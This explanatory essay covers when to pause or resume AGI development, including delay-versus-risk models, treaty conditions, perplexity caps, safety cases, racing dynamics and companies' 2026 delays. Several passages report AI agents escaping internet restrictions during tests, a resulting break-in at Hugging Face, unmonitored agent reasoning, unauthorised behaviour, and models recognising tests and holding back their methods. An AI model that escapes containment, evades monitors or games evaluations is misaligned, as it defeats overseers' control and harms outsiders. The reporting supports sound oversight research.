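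The figure also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, so a year's delay is in their interest if it cuts the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year, it would have to cut the risk by up to 10 percentage points. Bostrom therefore finds that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens the best delay.

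The example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's model. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate. Most people's risk is low now and rises as they age, so the model puts too many deaths in the early years of a delay. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, his basic formula gives a best delay of about 11 years in the case where he found 8.1 months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise during the wait. Still, his finding that the best delays are usually short depends partly on assuming a constant 2.5 per cent death rate.

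### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from economic growth rather than longer life. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that people use it, but carries some chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*(*c*),

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly extinction risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at $40,000, so *v* is about 6. At that value, growth of 10 per cent is worth an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, because 1 × 6 is less than 10. It is not worth a risk of 2 per cent.

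As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which translates consumption into well-being. Jones uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *ū* is a constant that makes life worth more than death, and *γ* measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the function becomes *ū* + log *c*, and well-being can rise without limit. When *γ* is above 1, well-being can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

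With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. If *γ* is 1, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk.

In a second model, people face the whole extinction risk once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for two levels of growth. The more extreme is a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

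| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer life | Singularity and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two points, while a doubled lifespan raises it by 24. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so longer life can offset the risk of extinction. His main case discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, half of it because people die. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. People could then take a 25 per cent risk of losing it and be no worse off on average.

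Jones and Bostrom use different models but agree that the case for accepting a large risk of extinction depends mainly on AI lengthening people's lives. An AI that only made people richer would justify a much smaller risk, unless people had unusually low risk aversion.

Jones's models compare using the AI with never using it, so his percentages don't show whether it would be better to wait. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has made the risk as low as possible. Even if accepting a 29 per cent risk is better than never having AGI, it makes no sense to accept it when a few years of research would lower it to 10 per cent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to decisions about pausing. A correction from August 2025 reports that an error in the original code had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

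This also explains an odd result about future generations. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for a singularity that also lengthens life rises above 90 per cent, even when *γ* is 3. Longer lives also mean a larger population in his model, so giving up the AI forever would mean losing enormous benefits. *Astronomical Waste* seems to say the opposite, that people who care about the distant future should put safety first, but the two are compatible because in Bostrom's reasoning people can wait and still have the benefits later.

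### Other dangers during a delay

A safe AGI might also reduce the state risks that accumulate during a delay, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the step risk of launching AGI. The break-even calculation also applies here, with humanity's chance of extinction replacing a person's chance of death. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year and that AGI would remove them. A year's delay would then have to cut the extinction risk from AGI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even.

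Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warns that selfish people should accept even more risk. An individual's chance of dying in a given year is probably much higher than humanity's chance of going extinct, so the individual loses more by waiting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that slowing technology in general can make extinction more likely. If dangerous technologies already exist, halting progress leaves people exposed to them. Faster progress brings protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They compare extinction risk to a Kuznets curve, in which a problem such as pollution grows as a country develops and then shrinks once the country can afford to deal with it. They conclude that the growth rate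 that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger against stopping all technological progress than against delaying AGI, because the 2024 version of their paper considers a speed-up across all sectors. A halt to AGI would let vaccine research continue, for example, though without whatever AGI could add. The argument also assumes that richer societies will choose more safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society is. This objection applies especially to AI, because companies and states cite fear of rivals as one reason for hurrying.

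### Whether the benefits require AGI

Most proposals for a halt would leave current and narrow AI in use. Researchers already use such systems to predict protein shapes and look for new drugs. If narrow AI and ordinary medicine could prevent half of the deaths that AGI would prevent, a year's delay to AGI would cause half as many extra deaths, and the break-even figure would fall from 0.75 points to less than 0.4.

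Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But cures developed by AGI would face many of the same obstacles. If trials and manufacturing hold medicine back more than a shortage of ideas does, getting AGI a year earlier would bring cures forward by less than a year. Bostrom's main models would then overstate the harm of delay, because in them death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds.

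He agrees that medical progress without AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years at a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows to 6.3 years if such progress lowers death rates to the level of healthy 20-year-olds. It grows to 14.9 years if people also discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3.

### Values and facts

Whether future people count is a disagreement about values. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the strict person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, leads to absurd results. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, most people would call that a catastrophe, yet little would be wrong with it on this view. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view on its own, but considers it a plausible part of a more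 complex one. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. But the total view, which does give everyone equal weight, could require people to accept millions of years of preventable deaths to reduce risk by one percentage point.

People's values also determine how much they discount later years and how much risk they will accept for a longer life. Some people think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, and Jones notes that they would accept less risk than his models allow. Others object to imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

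Other disagreements are about facts, and they can divide even people who share the same values. They concern how dangerous AGI would be today, how many deaths it would prevent, how much safer a year of research would make it, and whether a pause would have harmful side effects, such as a build-up of unused computing power.

On the illustrative figures above, a year's delay has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.1 points to be worthwhile for someone who counts all future people, and by up to 0.75 points for someone who counts only the living. Both should support a delay that cuts the risk by two points and oppose one that does not cut it at all. They should disagree only if the reduction falls between their two thresholds. Nobody has measured how large the reduction would be. Bostrom tries a wide range of rates of safety progress, and Jones describes the yearly risks in his first model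 as "completely made up".

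## How would anyone know that safety research was ready?

A halt that lasts until safety research matures can end safely only if someone can tell when it has matured. The test could be whether researchers have solved enough of the field's problems, or whether a particular AI system is safe enough for its developer's intended use. Medicines regulators use the second kind of test. They approve a drug when trials show that it is safe enough for the patients who will take it, whether or not pharmacology as a whole is mature. But a drug trial that goes wrong harms a limited number of people, while the harm from a superintelligence might not be limited. This is one reason most calls for AGI to wait set a condition on the whole field.

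### Scientific consensus and public support

Signatories to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want governments to ban work on superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the Statement, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

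Scientific consensus concerns how dangerous superintelligence would be, while public support concerns whether people accept the remaining danger. Neither can replace the other, because a popular vote would not make a system safe, and even good evidence of safety would not show that people wanted it. Requiring public support also responds to the objection that it is wrong to impose a risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it.

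The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description if scientists can eventually reach a consensus, but without one the prohibition is permanent in practice.

### Conditions for loosening a treaty

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how states that had agreed to limit AI would decide to relax the limit. It reviews earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties lists achievements that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

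Finke wants a condition for relaxing the limit to have four properties:

- Accuracy: states can meet the condition only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI work to block it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: each state keeps enough freedom to change its mind. Otherwise it may refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat.
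- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's grades for seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
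| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for lifting the limit gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date is unrelated to the risk, and developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the last year preparing to rush ahead. A record free of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because it would come from the weaker models that the treaty still allowed. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. A global AI project would remove the pressure on its members to race one another, but if the treaty required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

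Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, includes safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Finke admits that measuring it is an open problem. A council of experts could estimate the chance of extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, or it could judge solutions to a list of set problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problems might include proving mathematically that a system stays within certain bounds, or giving a complete account of the concepts behind a model's outputs. Finke doesn't recommend any particular item and thinks none would be sufficient alone.

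Finke then works through an example in which the NATO states and China agree to cap the compute used for each training run. A few states outside the agreement could still build frontier AI but are well behind. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The members fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic gains from it. On these assumptions, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

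Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. At the start, the members create an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society, and they need the members' approval. If the members have not agreed on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member can also leave at four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outside state acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

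The model for this is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on binding measures. Finke would instead impose the cap from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The organisation could then observe how safety research progresses under the cap before writing the conditions, but states would have to sign without knowing what they had to achieve.

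### Limits that rise in steps

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed replacing the single decision to resume with a series of smaller ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

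NDTV Profit (2026) reports that OpenAI wants limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because people might still lose control of it. OpenAI would therefore want limits even if alignment research succeeded completely. Altman writes that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

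perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that predicted the text with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

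Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores as logarithms, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2 or less. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

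That uncertainty is a reason to use a general measure. A test for hacking can only detect hacking ability, whereas a limit on perplexity could stop developers before they reach an ability that nobody had thought to test for. But developers can't know which perplexity score is safe if nobody can predict which abilities appear at which score.

Another advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it reflects more efficient training methods. If a developer finds a way to predict text better with the same compute, its score improves. But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching models to reason step by step made them far more capable without improving their scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between the scores of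 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would probably have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2.

Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best of these models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap did not cover.

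### Comparing one laboratory's score with another's

A shared limit requires scores that can be compared across developers, and nobody has them yet. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's caveat that developers train on different mixtures of data and use different texts to evaluate their models. OpenAI's scores come from a sample of company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model might do worse on that code only because it had learned from code in a different style.

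Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose another developer splits the four-token text into two tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/256. That model's perplexity is 16 instead of 4, although both models predicted the text equally well. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a text. Under a cap, a developer would also benefit from a bad score, which it could get by leaving material like the test text out of its training data.

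Pachocki thinks developers can find comparisons that work across companies if they commit to transparency. Even then, he cautions, evenly spaced limits on perplexity might allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence. Perplexity has a minimum because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Near it, a small improvement in the score could mean a large jump in intelligence.

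### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. The writer breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on norms for red-teaming safety cases (having people look for flaws in the argument) before first using a new model.

Suppose a company wants to test how well its agents can hack, and claims that the test will not harm outsiders. It might support this with two smaller claims, that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop any agent that did. It could test the first claim by paying hackers to try to break out, and the second by running drills with planted misbehaviour. Both claims turned out to be false in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers might not have found the security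 flaws in advance, but they could have asked what would alert the staff, and OpenAI would have had to admit that it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning.

A safety case covers only its stated use. A company that had justified releasing a model as a chatbot would need a new argument before it let the same model run AI research. Regulators could therefore allow some uses without deciding whether safety research as a whole was mature.

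The method is much weaker when the stated use is training a new model that might be dangerous even before its release. That model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from less capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject such evidence for a superintelligence.

### Who judges

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would judge whether there was a scientific consensus. Somebody would have to decide whose opinions count, and many of the researchers who know frontier models best work for companies that would profit from ending the ban. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the most promising ways to reduce them, but expects that their answers would currently contradict each other, with no clear majority.

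Finke recommends that the new organisation propose conditions and that states decide whether to accept them. States may be reluctant to give an expert council the final word, because it could weigh unemployment against extinction differently from a government, or be more cautious than any of them. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check that companies respect the limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them.

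The company seeking approval writes the argument in a safety case and controls most of the evidence. An independent reviewer can demand access, but the public may still have to trust the reviewer, as it does with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

### When models recognise tests

Models increasingly detect when people are testing them, which weakens any condition that depends on good behaviour in tests. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse. A panel of scientists would face the same problem because they would base their judgement largely on the same tests, and the public would rely on the scientists.

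Perplexity is less vulnerable because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. But perplexity measures capability, not safety. So OpenAI's proposal has a fairly robust test for when a developer has reached a limit, but a more fragile test for when the developer may go past it.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants that decision to depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a suitable milestone. Developers usually test such a monitor by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether the monitor catches it. But a model told to sabotage something may leave more obvious traces than one that does so unprompted, and a model that recognises a test might hold back its most effective methods.

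Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation would help. A proof that a system cannot exceed certain bounds would hold even if the system knew that people were watching. According to Finke, however, many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach. Strong containment is more practical, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at finding security flaws.

### Too strict or too loose

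The wording of a condition can settle the result before anyone runs a test. Finke describes how Zou and colleagues had testers spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected AI system. The testers succeeded on many of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. The system would have met a condition that no tester in the first trial succeed on all ten cases, but not a condition that nobody ever succeed on any case, which perhaps no system would meet.

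"Broad scientific consensus" has the same problem. If it means near unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place forever. If it means a simple majority, a company could build superintelligence while two-fifths of experts expected a disaster. OpenAI's milestone could also be read leniently or strictly. Astra might already meet a lenient version, given how well OpenAI's monitor did in the sabotage exercise, but no current model would meet a version that required people to understand everything behind its decisions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. A limit far beyond current models would restrict nobody for years.

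The proposals also differ in what happens if the judges cannot agree. The Statement's ban continues, whereas the cap in Finke's recommendation lapses unless the members agree to extend it. A powerful state that wanted to resume could therefore reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension, and the cap would end without anyone having to show that AI had become safer.

A regulator could decide when to end a halt by asking whether another year of waiting would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile, which is the comparison in Bostrom's model. This test doesn't demand perfect safety, but it can end a halt while AGI is still dangerous. If safety research stalls while the risk of catastrophe is still 20 per cent, another year of waiting achieves nothing, so the halt ends. To prevent this, governments would also have to set a maximum acceptable risk, and accept that AGI might never meet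 it.

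## Why do companies keep going when many of their own leaders want to slow down?

If one company holds a model back until it is safer, rivals that carry on may win its customers or reach AGI first. Every company may therefore keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem, which can be used to work out how much a leading team can do for safety without losing its lead.

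### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

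A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ. It can do that, which is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, or it can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

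*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A leader that tries to be more careful than this can make a disaster more likely. In the middle row, suppose the leader raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. Overtaking is now worth almost 0.3 to the follower and staying behind is worth 0.25, so the follower overtakes and builds the first AI with a safety level just under 0.3. With a bigger lead of 0.4, the same leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken.

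### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
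|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams always add to the danger when teams know everyone's capability or nobody's, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams add to the danger if cutting corners matters a lot for winning. They can reduce it if skill matters much more, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

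In the model, teams are, surprisingly, always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while a team without that information chooses one level of safety for every race it might be in. Knowing everyone's capability is often more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

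OpenAI published its perplexity scores to help create a shared measure of progress. In the model, such openness could make a close race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Their model also covers only information about capability. If a company instead learned how careful its rivals were being, it might find it easier to be careful itself.

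The authors suggest merging teams, reducing enmity through joint projects or shared discoveries, and favouring research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. They present their model as a simple one, in which every team has the same enmity towards every other and teams know a given team's capability either exactly or not at all. The model also leaves out much of what companies face. In it, teams earn nothing before the race ends, customers do not reward safety, and an accident at a losing team harms nobody.

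### Revenue, shareholders and staff

Much of what an AI company loses when a rival wins is commercial. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Most of that revenue came from businesses that built Anthropic's models into their own products. These customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so a company that falls behind can lose income long before anyone builds AGI.

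Training is also expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that has bought or rented that much hardware pays for most of it whether or not it is training a model.

Investors provide the money and expect a return. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The warning appears among the risk factors, where companies list what could hurt the value of their shares, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog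 post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Investors did not clearly punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model. But Tech Trenches reports that the index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

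Staff can push a company toward speed or caution. Researchers may leave a company that falls behind, but Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice.

Company leaders also have reasons to continue that have little to do with money, such as Amodei's wish to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A leader with that goal may want AI to develop more slowly but still not want to stop. So companies' decision to keep going does not by itself show that competition is forcing them to.

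### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published rules for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Some of these rules now depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

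Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

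That is close to what the model predicts. In the model, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a team with almost no lead takes almost none. Such a clause can be sensible for a single company, especially if its rival is less careful. But if several companies adopt one and the race is close, none of them has to stop.

A company can also change its rules without mentioning rivals. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safety measures without having published detailed tests for the warning signs that would show the fourth was needed. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level, including those warning signs, before it trained models that required the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system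 in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level.

### Competition to be careful

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks his Race to the Top can counteract it, partly through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

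Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no reward for safety, but one is easy to add. Suppose that a good reputation restores half of the score a team loses by being careful, so that its score is *c* − *s*/2. The leader can then be twice as careful. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Reputation would have to restore 80 per cent of the loss to remove the danger completely. The race can therefore still be dangerous even if Amodei is right that the effect is strong.

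Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, other leading developers released their own versions. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, as Anthropic had. But rivals can copy the public part of a practice more easily than the willingness to lose money over it, and the safety policies remained voluntary. OpenAI's clause about competitors also came ten months before Anthropic's similar change, so weaker rules may spread the same way stronger ones do.

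### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would try to organise a debate about how companies could verify a slowdown. It wrote that without a coordinated global slowdown, developers would stay "locked in a competition with one another" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to honour it.

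The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed a month later and has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies. Many of them have a large say in what their companies build, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories worried that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

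The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down, and signing did not commit their companies to anything. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

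On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents could do. He thought more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within 6 to 12 months. He wanted to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

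Amodei's plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other states. Anthropic took the first step alone. The second is harder, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. He said some useful forms of coordination would need government support, but companies should start setting standards without waiting for legislation.

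Other company leaders responded quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, so companies could not count on the government help that parts of the plan required.

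The leaders' agreement was narrower than it sounded. In Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will stay rapid, though he accepts that safety work would slow OpenAI down and says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

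### The delays of 2026

Companies did more than sign statements in 2026. The table lists the main voluntary delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company acted alone.

| Delay | Trigger | Length | What stopped | Cost reported | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Danger of misuse | February to June | General release | A large part of a lead of several months | That the public had no access |
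| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Part of the training of its latest models | "Great cost", no total | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent got past internet restrictions | No end date set | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | "A real competitive cost", no figure | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
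| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Indefinite | A release planned for October | None given | That no release took place |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident; better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Six weeks in a race measured in months | Anthropic's prospectus and statements |
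| Anthropic's waiting rule | Fear of full recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of that model in capability research | None given | Nobody named to check it |

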